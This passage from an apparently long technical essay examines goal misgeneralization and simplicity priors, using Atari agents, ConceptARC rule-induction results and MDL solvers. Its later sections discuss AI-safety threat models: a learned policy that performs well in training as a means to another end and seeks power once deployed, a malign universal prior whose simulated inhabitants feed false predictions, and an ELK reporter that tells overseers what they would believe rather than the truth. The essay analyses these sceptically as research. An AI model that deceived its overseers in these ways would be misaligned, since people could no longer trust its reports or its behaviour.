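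Every type of agent lost performance overall. SCoBots had the smallest drop, about 20%, and lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games in the human study. Among the pixel networks, IMPALA stood out for staying above expert human level on average, although it lost more than half its performance on 10 of those 15 games.

Agents that received objects instead of raw pixels coped well with new colors, as in Boxing, but their scores still fell sharply after most changes to how a game works. In MsPacman, six types of object-based agent, including SCoBots, scored between 3,620 and 6,211 in the original maze and between 90 and 548 in the new one. The maze is especially hard for SCoBots because their list of objects doesn't include walls.

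Blüml and colleagues interpret these drops as proof that the agents learned misaligned policies, which seems too strong. A drop in an easier game suggests that the agent depended on something the change removed, but it doesn't show that the agent is skillfully pursuing another goal. A chicken that never crosses an empty road looks more like a loss of capability. The Kangaroo result has another explanation. With no monkeys or coconuts, people's scores rose from 460 to 2,431 and the pixel agent's fell from 13,525 to 0. An agent whose reward taught it to punch monkeys can't score that way once they are removed.

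### The tree, the objects or the pruning

The repaired SCoBots had a decision tree, object inputs and a vocabulary pruned by people. We can rule out the tree as the cause of their robustness in Pong, because the unpruned SCoBots also had trees and object inputs but failed when the opponent was hidden. The repaired tree is a copy of a network trained on the pruned inputs, so the network must have learned to play without relying on the opponent before it was copied. The tree's contribution was to give people a way to discover that the unpruned agents relied on the opponent.

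Pruning was enough to fix the problem, but another experiment shows it isn't necessary. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, trained neural agents on Pong with six kinds of input. None of the agents had a tree, and the opponent stayed in their training inputs. The scores below are averages over the middle half of the runs.

| What the neural agent receives | Ordinary Pong | Lazy opponent | Hidden opponent |
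|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale frames | 21.00 | −4.38 | not given |
| Frames with the background removed | 21.00 | 20.00 | 21.00 |
| White boxes in place of objects | 21.00 | 11.25 | 21.00 |
| Boxes shaded by type of object | 21.00 | 8.25 | 21.00 |
| A separate layer for each type of object | 21.00 | 12.44 | 21.00 |
| A list of object properties, such as positions | 21.00 | −21.00 | −20.88 |

All six agents had perfect scores in ordinary Pong, so those scores did not reveal how differently they would perform against the lazy opponent. The four that saw pictures of objects kept much or all of their performance. The one that received the objects as a list of numbers lost every point, doing worse than the agent that saw ordinary frames. The effect of object inputs therefore depended on their format, and the worst result came from the list, which resembles what a program policy usually reads.

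The researchers attribute this to networks picking up the cue that is easiest to extract from their input. Image networks are built to detect patterns among neighboring pixels, and the ball has to come close to the paddle to bounce off it, so they can easily detect how the two relate. In a list of numbers, the ball's height is no closer to the paddle's height than the opponent's height is. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the agent given grayscale frames had the same kind of network and still did badly. Removing the background must have helped in some other way.

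Scores vary between experiments. With the background removed from the frames, agents scored 20 against the lazy opponent in this study but only 12 in the HackAtari study. With white boxes, reported scores ranged from −2 to 20. The researchers acknowledge that the benefit wasn't consistent across games. IMPALA used ordinary pixels, and its score fell only from 9 to 6 against the lazy opponent.

We can't tell from the HackAtari results why SCoBots had the smallest overall drop. SCoBots differ from the pixel networks in their inputs, their hand-written relations and the form of the policy, and it's unclear how much people pruned the versions tested. In Karel, giving a neural network the same sparse observations as the programs removed most of the programs' advantage. A similar test here would be to give a network exactly the relations a SCoBot's tree receives and run both on all the altered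 games.

None of these comparisons varies program length alone. INTERPRETER would make that easy because its users set the maximum tree size, and Kohler and colleagues already tried sizes from 16 to 64 nodes. Running those trees against the lazy opponent would show whether smaller trees rely more or less on watching the opponent. But if all the trees copied a network that watches the opponent, they would probably all do the same. A fairer test would let each tree use both the ball and the opponent, and score it on how well it plays the game.

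## Rules that language models state for ConceptARC puzzles

People read a decision tree and discovered that the Pong agents were tracking the wrong object. A language model can state its rule in plain English, which allows a similar check on puzzles where several rules fit the examples. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) introduced 480 such puzzles. Each one shows a few pairs of colored grids, the second a transformed version of the first. The solver has to infer the transformation and apply it to a new grid, and only an exact match counts. The format comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), but these puzzles are simpler. They cover 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", with ten tasks per concept and three test grids per task.

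ConceptARC puzzles are rule-induction tasks. No agent acts or earns reward in them, so a wrong answer isn't goal misgeneralization. They are still relevant because the solver must pick one explicit rule among several that fit the demonstrations, which correspond to an agent's training levels. The test grid may or may not distinguish between those rules.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked three language models for a rule as well as an answer. (They posted the study in October 2025 and have since revised it.) For people, they used answers and rules from the 2023 study. Judges then sorted the rules into three kinds:

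- Correct-intended rules fit the demonstrations and use the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind.
- Correct-unintended rules fit the demonstrations in some other way.
- Incorrect rules don't fit the demonstrations.

The sorting takes some judgment. When four judges independently sorted 192 rules, any two of them agreed 84.8% of the time on average.

In the text version of a puzzle, each grid is a table of digits that stand for colors. OpenAI's o3, at medium reasoning effort, got 77.1% of these puzzles right, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 66.0%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 got 60.2%. People, who saw the puzzles as pictures, got 73.0% right on their first attempt.

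The judges sorted the rules that all three models stated when they could also run Python code. The table shows what kind of rule came with each right answer.

| Solver | Right answers | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
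| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

Excluding unclear and missing rules, 91.1% of the rules people gave were the intended ones. But the 2023 study collected no rules from people who answered wrongly, who may also have been following unintended rules. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that programs similar to the intended rule reproduce about half of people's non-trivial wrong answers to ARC tasks.

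The models stated rules with their wrong answers, so we can calculate from the published percentages how often each kind of rule led to a wrong grid.

| Model | Intended rules | Of these, wrong grid | Unintended rules | Of these, wrong grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 275 | 11 (4%) | 137 | 61 (45%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 276 | 64 (23%) | 70 | 45 (64%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 221 | 11 (5%) | 105 | 48 (46%) |

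An unintended rule therefore failed about half the time, even though it fitted every demonstration. In the other half, the test grid didn't distinguish it from the intended rule, and only someone who read the rule could have noticed the problem. (Some of Claude's wrong grids were right but in the wrong format.)

A model may not have used the rule it states. The judges found that the stated rule matched the model's own grid in 92% to 98% of text puzzles, which is reassuring but doesn't show how the model arrived at the grid. The kind of rule a model stated also varied between runs. Over three runs on 48 puzzles, it stayed the same in only about 55% of cases. Neural agents trained with different random seeds varied similarly.

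### Sorting shapes by color code

For one puzzle, the models stated all three kinds of rule. Claude's rule removed the top and bottom shapes, as intended. o3's rule removed all the smallest shapes, which didn't fit every demonstration. Gemini's rule sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the digit representing each shape's color, and removed the first two. It fitted every demonstration but gave the wrong test grid.

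The digits are arbitrary. Blue happens to be 1 and yellow happens to be 4. But once colors are numbers, "the lowest color" is as easy to express as "the smallest shape". We can see how much this matters by writing both rules in a small language like the coin room's, with 4 bits per token:

```
sort row drop first drop last
sort size color drop first drop second
```

The intended rule has 6 tokens, or 24 bits, and Gemini's has 7, or 28 bits. A simplicity prior favors the intended rule by 16 to 1. Now suppose colors are plain labels that a program can only test for equality. Gemini's rule then has to supply its own ordering of the nine colors other than black, which takes

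$$\log_2 9! \approx 18.5 \text{ bits}.$$

The odds in favor of the intended rule rise to about 5.8 million to 1. Ordering only the colors that are ever tied would take fewer bits. Writing colors as digits made the unintended rule about 360,000 times more likely under the prior, even though it added nothing to the picture.

People choose the primitives of a domain-specific language deliberately, but here the ordering of colors came with the file format, and nobody intended it as a feature.

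To see how much models depend on the digits, Beger and colleagues replaced them with symbols such as `?` and `&` and tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on the original ARC tasks. Its accuracy fell from 77.2% and 80.8% in two runs with digits to 63.2% and 67.1% with symbols. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 tasks, it fell from about 23% to about 15%. They suspect the model had overfitted to the digits and may have been using numerical shortcuts. But they measured only its answers in this test, so the symbols may simply have been harder for the model to read.

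### Would a preference for short rules help?

These models were not searching for the shortest rule, and some of their unintended rules were very long. For a puzzle about extracting one copy of a repeating pattern, o3's rule was a five-step procedure for trimming rows and columns. Other rules amounted to a separate case for each demonstration. A preference for short rules would penalize both kinds of rule, as it did the program that needed separate cases for red and blue walls.

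Searching over short programs would do less to prevent an unintended rule that is itself short. In one puzzle, the solver had to find the bottom shape in a pile of overlapping shapes. Claude's rule picked the color that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. This works because other shapes hide parts of the bottom one, and it would have given the right answer on all three test grids. The intended rule may well be longer, because a table of digits doesn't record which shape lies on top. For this concept, 71% of the models' rules that fitted the demonstrations in text puzzles were unintended, the highest share among the 16 concepts.

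More reasoning didn't bring o3 much closer to the intended rules either. It mostly helped o3 find unintended rules that fit the examples. By the same kind of count, raising its effort from low to medium on text puzzles without Python reduced incorrect rules from 118 to 81, but increased unintended rules from 99 to 136 and intended rules only from 257 to 262.

Access to Python made little difference when the puzzles were given as text. At medium reasoning effort, it slightly lowered all three models' accuracy, and o3 stated 137 unintended rules with it and 136 without. But when the puzzles were given as pictures, Python raised o3's accuracy from 5.6% to 29.2%, probably because o3 could use image-processing code to read the grid. Claude and Gemini gained less than two percentage points.

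Of o3's rules that fitted the demonstrations, 34% were unintended when the puzzles were given as text, 16% when they were given as pictures, and 32% when they were given as pictures and o3 could run Python. One explanation is that Python let o3 turn the pictures back into numbers, which made numerical shortcuts available again. But o3 found a fitting rule for only 174 puzzles from pictures alone, compared with 398 from text, and those 174 may have been easier, so the comparison suggests but does not establish that vocabulary affects the kind of rule o3 states.

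### Solvers that minimize description length

Some ARC solvers do use description length. Ferré (2023), in *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models*, describes a solver that represents each task by two patterns, one for the input grids and one for the output grids. The patterns can leave details open, and the output pattern can refer to parts of the input, such as the color of the larger square. The solver tries to minimize

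$$L(M) + \alpha L(D \mid M),$$

where $L(M)$ is the length of the patterns and $L(D \mid M)$ is the number of bits needed to fill in the rest of the demonstration grids. The factor $\alpha$ gives the data extra weight, as if the solver had seen each demonstration $\alpha$ times.

The search starts with two patterns that specify nothing. At each step it makes the change that reduces the total length most, until no change helps. In a task with a small square on top of a large one, the final patterns took 168.7 bits. The output grids needed no further bits because the patterns predicted them exactly. A last step removes details of the input pattern that don't affect the answer, such as the background being black.

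*MADIL* (Ferré, 2025) presents a stronger version of this solver. For comparison, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) had the language model Qwen3.8-27B answer each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle and then write a Python program for it in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*. They kept programs that reproduced every demonstration, without favoring short ones. The table shows how often such a program or pattern still failed the test.

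| Solver | Fitted every demonstration | Also passed the test | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferré, ARC training tasks | 102 | 94 | 8% |
| Ferré, ARC evaluation tasks | 32 | 23 | 28% |
| MADIL, ARC evaluation tasks | 69 | 57 | 17% |
| Nguyen and Trinh, original model | 98 | 76 | 22% |
| Nguyen and Trinh, fine-tuned model | 37 | 27 | 27% |

The solvers that minimize description length don't clearly do better or worse. The comparison is rough because the solvers had different vocabularies and Qwen3.8-27B faced harder tasks. Ferré's solvers could also make more than one guess per test grid, though their first guess was usually the right one.

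Ferré traces some of the earlier solver's failures to a "misleading invariant", a property that stayed the same in all the demonstrations but not in the test, which is close to a proxy. In MADIL, most failures on the training tasks came from contrived expressions that compensated for a wrong description of the grid. MDL should have rejected these as too long, and Ferré concludes that the description lengths may need revising. Contrived expressions were more likely when there were few demonstrations or when the solver allowed long expressions. Both conditions make it easier for a wrong rule to fit by chance, so this is some evidence for limiting length.

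Ferré also varied $\alpha$ in MADIL while keeping the vocabulary fixed, which comes close to varying only the preference for brevity. Lowering $\alpha$ from 100 to 10 made no difference, but lowering it to 1, which is ordinary MDL, lost 6 of 71 tasks. These losses don't necessarily mean that the solver chose proxies, because a strong preference for brevity can stop the search before it reaches a pattern that fits. The test used only tasks that some version of MADIL had already solved, so it was much better at detecting losses than gains.

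Neither solver is guaranteed to find the shortest description. MADIL's correct solutions averaged 15.2 elements, far more than a search that tries every program in order of increasing length could usually reach.

Logical rules have had similar problems. The solver in *Program Synthesis using Inductive Logic Programming for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2024) requires rules to fit at least two demonstrations, rather than all of them, because in one task a program that fitted them all was needlessly complex. But in that task, a program that fitted only the two demonstrations with horizontal lines would fail on the test grid, which has vertical lines.

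Solving one puzzle with an explicit program is also weak evidence that a solver can handle related puzzles. Odouard and Mitchell (2022), in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, tested a program-search solver that had correctly identified the color of the topmost stripe in one ARC task. It solved only 29% of 14 new tasks about top and bottom. Each new task came with its own demonstrations, so the low score means that the solver often failed to find the right program, not that one program misgeneralized.

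### Newer models and more demonstrations

Several generations of models have come out since the three whose rules the judges sorted. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models, which solved an average of 54.4% of the original ConceptARC puzzles. Those puzzles have been public since 2023, so they may be in the models' training data.

The researchers therefore generated 1,600 new tasks on the same concepts, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids. The average fell to 31.2%. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93.2% of tasks but all ten in only 23.2%, so a single test grid would have made many of its solutions look more reliable than they were. The researchers didn't classify the rules, so some of these failures may come from misapplying the right rule.

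*PotARCin* (2026) tests newer models' grasp of a rule more directly, by asking them to define it, recognize examples of it, create new examples, edit them and run the rule in reverse. On the original ARC tasks, the share of tasks on which a model passed all five tests was 25 to 52 percentage points below the share of grids it got right. There is therefore still a gap between getting the answer right and understanding the intended rule, although it may be smaller than these figures suggest, because a model can know a rule and still fail to reverse it.

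Mondorf and colleagues trained a network with only 18 million parameters on the demonstrations from their new tasks. With three demonstrations per task, it got 17.6% of the test grids right and completely solved 2% of tasks. With 24, it got 77.4% of the grids right and completely solved 58.3% of tasks, outperforming every language model they tested. They attribute the lower scores to partial rules and shortcuts that the network could learn from three examples. The extra examples also gave it more practice, so ruling out shortcuts may account for only part of the gain.

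Designers can also choose demonstrations to rule out particular mistakes. When Nguyen and Trinh generated training tasks, they required up to eight rules similar to the intended one to each fail on at least two of a task's six grid pairs. Twelve simple shortcut solvers also had to fail. Nguyen and Trinh assigned new colors in every pair, which would make it hard for a rule like Gemini's to fit them all. Training on these tasks didn't improve their models' scores on ARC-AGI-2, but those scores count correct grids and don't show which rules the models had learned.

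## Arguments about searching all short programs

Most of the languages in these experiments were small, and their designers' choice of primitives helped determine which goal had the shorter program. A universal language, such as Python or Lisp with unlimited memory, can express any computation. Searching its programs from the shortest upward would not quite remove the designers' influence, and it could also return programs that no small language can express.

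### How much the language still matters

As Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) explain in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, the Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of an object $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ and then halts. The invariance theorem limits how much this depends on the language. For any two universal languages there is a constant $C$ such that, for every $x$,

$$|K_1(x)-K_2(x)|\le C.$$

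The lengths of the shortest Lisp and Java programs for $x$ differ by at most a constant that does not depend on $x$. Putting a compiler, written in Lisp, that runs Java programs in front of the shortest Java program for $x$ gives a Lisp program for $x$. The shortest Lisp program is therefore longer than the shortest Java program by at most the length of the compiler, which is the same for every $x$. A compiler written in Java that runs Lisp programs gives the corresponding bound in the other direction.

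The constant hardly matters for very long strings, but the shortest programs for two goals may differ by only a few bits. Changing the language can lengthen one goal's program by up to the length of a compiler from the old language to the new one, and shorten the other's by up to the length of a compiler in the opposite direction. In the coin room, the two goals differed by 20 bits, and adding a few primitives to the language erased the difference. Even if each compiler were only 100 bits long, a change of language could reverse which goal has the shorter program.

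The universal prior applies the simplicity prior to all programs at once. If we feed random bits to a universal machine, a particular program of $|p|$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-|p|}$. The prior probability of some data $x$ is the total for all programs whose output begins with $x$:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,\to\,x\ldots}2^{-|p|}.$$

Changing the language in which programs are written has fairly little effect on prediction with this prior. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that for a deterministic computable sequence, the change alters the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. Each mistake is evidence against the programs that made it. But if the intended goal and the proxy imply the same behavior throughout training, training can't remove any extra prior weight that the language gave the proxy.

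### An agent with a bad prior

The situation is worse for agents. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, an idealized agent that weights all computable environments by a universal prior and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. They show that an unlucky choice of programming language can make AIXI follow almost any policy.

Let $\pi$ be a computable policy, $\xi$ an ordinary universal mixture of environments, and $\varepsilon$ a small number. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and pays nothing forever after the first deviation. The new mixture is

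$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

which still gives some weight to every computable environment, so it counts as universal. While the agent follows $\pi$, the two parts make identical predictions and no observation can shift the weight between them. The agent goes on giving $\nu$ a probability of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. It therefore expects at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ from deviating, and won't deviate while it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from $\pi$. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

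If $\pi$ is walking right to the wall and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent is 99% sure that any other behavior would end its rewards for good. If the coin later appears at random, walking right still collects it one time in eleven. That is well above 1%, so the agent keeps walking right, even if it estimates its own success rate correctly and still receives the true reward.

Programs for the ordinary machine need only 7 extra bits to run on the machine that defines this prior. Leike and Hutter object that requiring short compilers in both directions would just move the problem to the choice of a reference machine.

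Strictly, this is a failure of exploration. The agent is maximizing the right reward but has a false belief about what would happen if it acted differently. The usual remedy is to make it explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random and acts for a while as if it were true. Exploration produces evidence that distinguishes between hypotheses and that the agent would otherwise never see, but Leike and Hutter warn that one agent guaranteed to explore has to take actions that it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous. Limiting computation doesn't automatically help either. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) constructs a prior that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with bounds on time and program length, from acting at all.

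### Short programs that search

A preference for short programs applies to the whole program, and the shortest way to solve many problems may be to include a general search routine. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) hypothesizes that penalizing description length favors mesa-optimizers, its term for learned programs that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective.

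Suppose there are 1,000 training mazes of 20 by 20 squares, and each takes 50 moves to solve. At 2 bits per move, a program that stores every route needs about 100,000 bits. A breadth-first search of 200 tokens, at 5 bits each, solves them all with about 1,000 bits. It also needs a test for where to stop, and `at_coin` and `at_corner` both take 5 bits. If the coin was always in the corner, a preference for shorter programs strongly favors search over stored routes but does not favor either test.

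In a new maze, the stored routes would fail clumsily, while the search routine would find an efficient path to the wrong place. So favoring short programs can preserve an agent's capability without correcting its goal. The argument shows only that a short program doesn't guarantee the right goal, not that the goal will be wrong.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) mention a more extreme case in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a policy that does well in training as a means to some other end and seeks power once it is deployed. Many different ends could motivate the same good behavior in training, so a preference for short programs could select whichever end is shortest to state. But such a program also has to work out that it is in training and what would score well there. Nobody has shown that doing all this takes fewer bits than stating the intended goal.

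It is unclear how far this applies to neural networks. A fixed-size network has a fixed amount of computation per action, and training doesn't search for the shortest description of the network's behavior. The paper expresses less confidence that realistic training methods select for mesa-optimizers.

### Reasoners inside the prior

Christiano has also argued that the universal prior may be "malign". Mark Xu's summary, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, starts from the fact that very short programs can produce rich universes, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. If such a universe runs long enough, intelligent beings may evolve in it. They might realize that people elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions, and try to influence those decisions by controlling what their universe outputs. They would supply accurate predictions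 until a decision mattered to them, and then supply a false one.

This would be a program that fits all the training data because somebody inside it is trying to fit them. The question is how its length compares with that of an honest program. Wei Dai's accounting, which *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* quotes, assumes that both universes have the same laws of physics $P$:

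$$\begin{aligned}\text{honest:}\quad & K(P)+K(\text{our starting conditions}\mid P)+K(\text{pointer to us}),\\ \text{simulated:}\quad & K(P)+K(\text{their starting conditions}\mid P)+K(\text{pointer to the simulation}).\end{aligned}$$

The bits needed to describe the laws cancel, and the program doesn't need to describe the simulators separately, because they evolve from the starting conditions. Wei Dai then supposes that the simulators run a trillion simulations of us, each with about the same weight as the real version. Together, the simulations would have the weight of a program 40 bits shorter. But specifying one simulation among a trillion generally takes about 40 bits too, so the argument depends heavily on the assumption of equal weights.

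In the comments on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a critic pointed out that the inhabitants can't observe which events in their universe produce the output. In a small example with 80 output instructions and three options for each, guessing them all correctly takes about 127 bits. Christiano replied that most sets of instructions produce garbage and don't matter, and that the inhabitants could control many of the remaining ones at once. An honest program also has to pick out a particular camera on Earth, which nobody built to be easy to find. He added that a civilization could attempt all this with a probability of just 1%, which would add 7 bits.

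*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a related doubt. The inhabitants would have to understand the universal prior well enough to control it, even though they can't compute it. One reply is that such gaps between understanding something and being able to compute it are common, since algorithms for the same problem differ enormously in efficiency.

All these replies are about constants that nobody has estimated. The post that quotes Wei Dai is by a former skeptic who now thinks the argument isn't obviously flawed. It lists demanding conditions, among them that the other universe is simple, produces life fairly early and has inhabitants who care about influencing ours. The hypothesis that they interfere also becomes less probable each time an important moment passes without interference. The author guesses that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice", which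 seems reasonable. The argument is a good reason not to treat the universal prior as safe by definition, but it is weak evidence about any search that someone might run.

### Preferences and mistakes

Instead of writing a reward function, designers might infer the goal from what people do. People make mistakes, so the learner has to separate what a person wants from how well they pursue it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a preference for short descriptions can't separate the two.

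They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains the person's biases and errors. A pair fits if $p(R)=\pi$, where $\pi$ is the person's actual policy. The proof then takes four steps:

1. From any pair that fits, one short operation recovers the policy: apply $p$ to $R$.
2. From the policy, short operations build three degenerate pairs that also fit. In one, the planner ignores its input and always returns $\pi$, and the reward is zero everywhere. In another, the planner greedily maximizes immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The last reverses both parts of this, so the person minimizes the opposite reward.
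3. Combining these operations adds at most $c$ bits, where $c$ is small in any reasonable language. This holds for every pair that fits, including the shortest. Each degenerate pair is therefore within $c$ bits of the shortest possible description.
4. Define a reversed planner by $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. Then $(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$, so the reversed pair fits too. Reversing twice restores the original, so the two lengths differ by at most $c$.

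The last step means that the prior odds between a person's true preferences and their exact opposite are at most $2^c$ to 1, in either direction.

Someone playing in the coin room might usually collect the coin but sometimes walk past it. They might want the coin but be careless, want exactly what they did each time, or hate coins and be terrible at avoiding them. Moving the coin doesn't help tell these explanations apart, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, and all three explanations predict that behavior perfectly.

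They also conjecture that the true pair is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. A true account of someone's biases has to include many details, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so the policy alone may not determine which ones are. If the conjecture is wrong, the true pair is about as long as the degenerate ones, and a simplicity prior still couldn't pick it out.

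The theorem doesn't apply when designers can score outcomes directly, as they can in the coin room. It does apply to systems like the flight-booking assistant of Shah and colleagues, which inferred a customer's preferences from past choices. Such systems rely on an assumption about how people choose, for example that they nearly always pick what they like best. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that somebody has to supply them.

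Reading a program might help identify an agent's goal when the program's length doesn't. In one example, Alice holds a full house at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have inferred from his confidence that he has the better hand. A program that estimates her chances from the cards suggests the first motive, and one that estimates them from Bob's behavior suggests the second. But this works only if variables like `card_estimate` represent what their names suggest, and the mislabeled rule for eating fish in NUDGE shows that they may not.

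### What a person would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* is about getting truthful answers from a model that has information its overseers lack. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond, and a predictor forecasts what the security camera will show. Under some plans, the diamond would be stolen but the camera would still show a convincing picture of it. The designers therefore train a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

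People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. Two different kinds of reporter do equally well on these cases: a direct translator, which puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms, and a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ when the video is misleading, so the human simulator is a proxy, much as walking to the wall is.

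Christiano and colleagues first consider a penalty on complexity. This would favor the translator if locating a few concepts takes a shorter program than modeling human reasoning, which the simulator has to do. But the translator's length, unlike the simulator's, depends on the predictor. If the predictor represents the world in terms far removed from ours, such as atoms or fields, the translator could be longer than the simulator, and the penalty would then select the simulator.

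Mistaken labels make this worse. Suppose people answer 100 of 10,000 training questions wrongly. The simulator reproduces their mistakes, but an MDL learner has to list them as exceptions to the translator, at a cost of

$$\log_2\binom{10{,}000}{100}\approx 803 \text{ bits}.$$

So the truthful reporter would have to be more than 803 bits shorter to win.

These are deliberate worst cases. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one plausible world in which it fails, and they don't claim to know how long either reporter would be in practice. They also found it hard to repair the method by adding penalties. Some entries in a later contest tried to detect the simulator by testing whether it was useful for predicting people. The Alignment Research Center replied in its *ELK prize results* that if simulation is much shorter and faster than translation, a scrambled version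 of the simulator would be too. The scrambled version would escape detection because it wouldn't be useful for predicting people.

### Search that is out of reach

The most obvious reply to all four arguments is that nobody can carry out such a search. Grünwald and Vitányi note that no program can compute $K(x)$ for every $x$. One can find ever shorter programs for an object, but the process is too slow, and one generally can't tell whether a shorter program remains. Even the coin room's language, which has only 16 tokens, allows about $10^{36}$ strings of 30 tokens.

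This reply weakens as search methods improve, though more against some arguments than others. The language model in the SparseMaze experiment wrote its breadth-first search without anyone trying all the shorter programs. Current methods can therefore already find programs that contain a search routine. They can also find models of what people would say. A search guided by a language model doesn't return the shortest program, so arguments based on program length apply to it less directly, but it can still return programs that pursue proxies.

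Simulated civilizations are different because, even with a better way of proposing programs, checking a universe's predictions would still require running the entire universe. The reply never had much force against Armstrong and Mindermann's result, since anyone who has a person's policy can build the degenerate pairs immediately.

### Keeping the language small

The coin room's language cannot express a civilization, a model of human belief or a general planner. No search can return a program that the grammar excludes, so this reply holds however strong the search becomes. It fails when designers enlarge the language, which they have reason to do for harder tasks. The SparseMaze program, for example, was written in Python, which can express any computable function.

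A small language can also help a learner infer preferences. If it allows only planners that usually choose the best option, it excludes most of the degenerate pairs. But the designers have then written a normative assumption into the grammar, and the learner will be wrong wherever people depart from it. The language also still allows short proxies, such as walking to the wall.

### Penalizing running time

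The ranking also changes if slow programs pay a penalty. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two ways of adding running time $t$ to length $l$:

$$Kt=l+\log t,\qquad KT=l+t.$$

$Kt$ and $KT$ differ enormously for slow programs. A simulated universe that runs for $10^{30}$ steps adds only about 100 bits under $Kt$, which counts the base-2 logarithm of the running time, but $10^{30}$ under $KT$, which counts the running time itself. $Kt$ might not exclude the programs that Christiano worries about, while $KT$ certainly would. But $KT$ would also exclude a faithful simulation of our own universe, so the search would be limited to quick approximations.

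In the maze example, a time penalty could replace the inner search with stored routes that are useless in any new maze. If breadth-first search examines all 400 squares in each of the 1,000 mazes, at one step per square, its total under $KT$ is about 401,000, including program length. The stored routes take 50 steps per maze, for a total of 150,000 including program length, so they score better. Under $Kt$, the search routine still scores much better. *Risks from Learned Optimization* argues more generally that time penalties push training to work out useful rules in advance, which leaves less searching for the learned program to do, but those rules may not serve the intended goal.

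A time penalty does not favor the intended goal in the coin room either. On a training level, the wall-seeking and intended programs both make 9 moves, but the wall-seeking program makes 10 tests and the intended program makes 19, so the penalty slightly increases the wall-seeking program's lead.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that neither penalty is enough to infer a person's preferences. A planner that ignores its input and returns the person's policy runs about as fast as the policy itself.

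The reply is most promising for truthful reporting, because a human simulator has to work out what a person would conclude, while a direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues give two ways this could still fail. If the predictor is very large, even looking up the relevant facts may take longer than simulating a person whose reasoning is fairly simple. A false answer is also sometimes available sooner than the true one. For example, once a competent robber disables the camera, it is settled that people will think the diamond is safe, even though the robber has not yet decided whether to steal it.

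So this reply can also weaken as systems grow, because larger predictors take longer to translate and larger computing budgets allow slower programs. Christiano and colleagues still leave it open for research. To make it work, designers would need training questions that people can answer correctly but that are hard enough that simulating a person's reasoning takes longer than translating the predictor.
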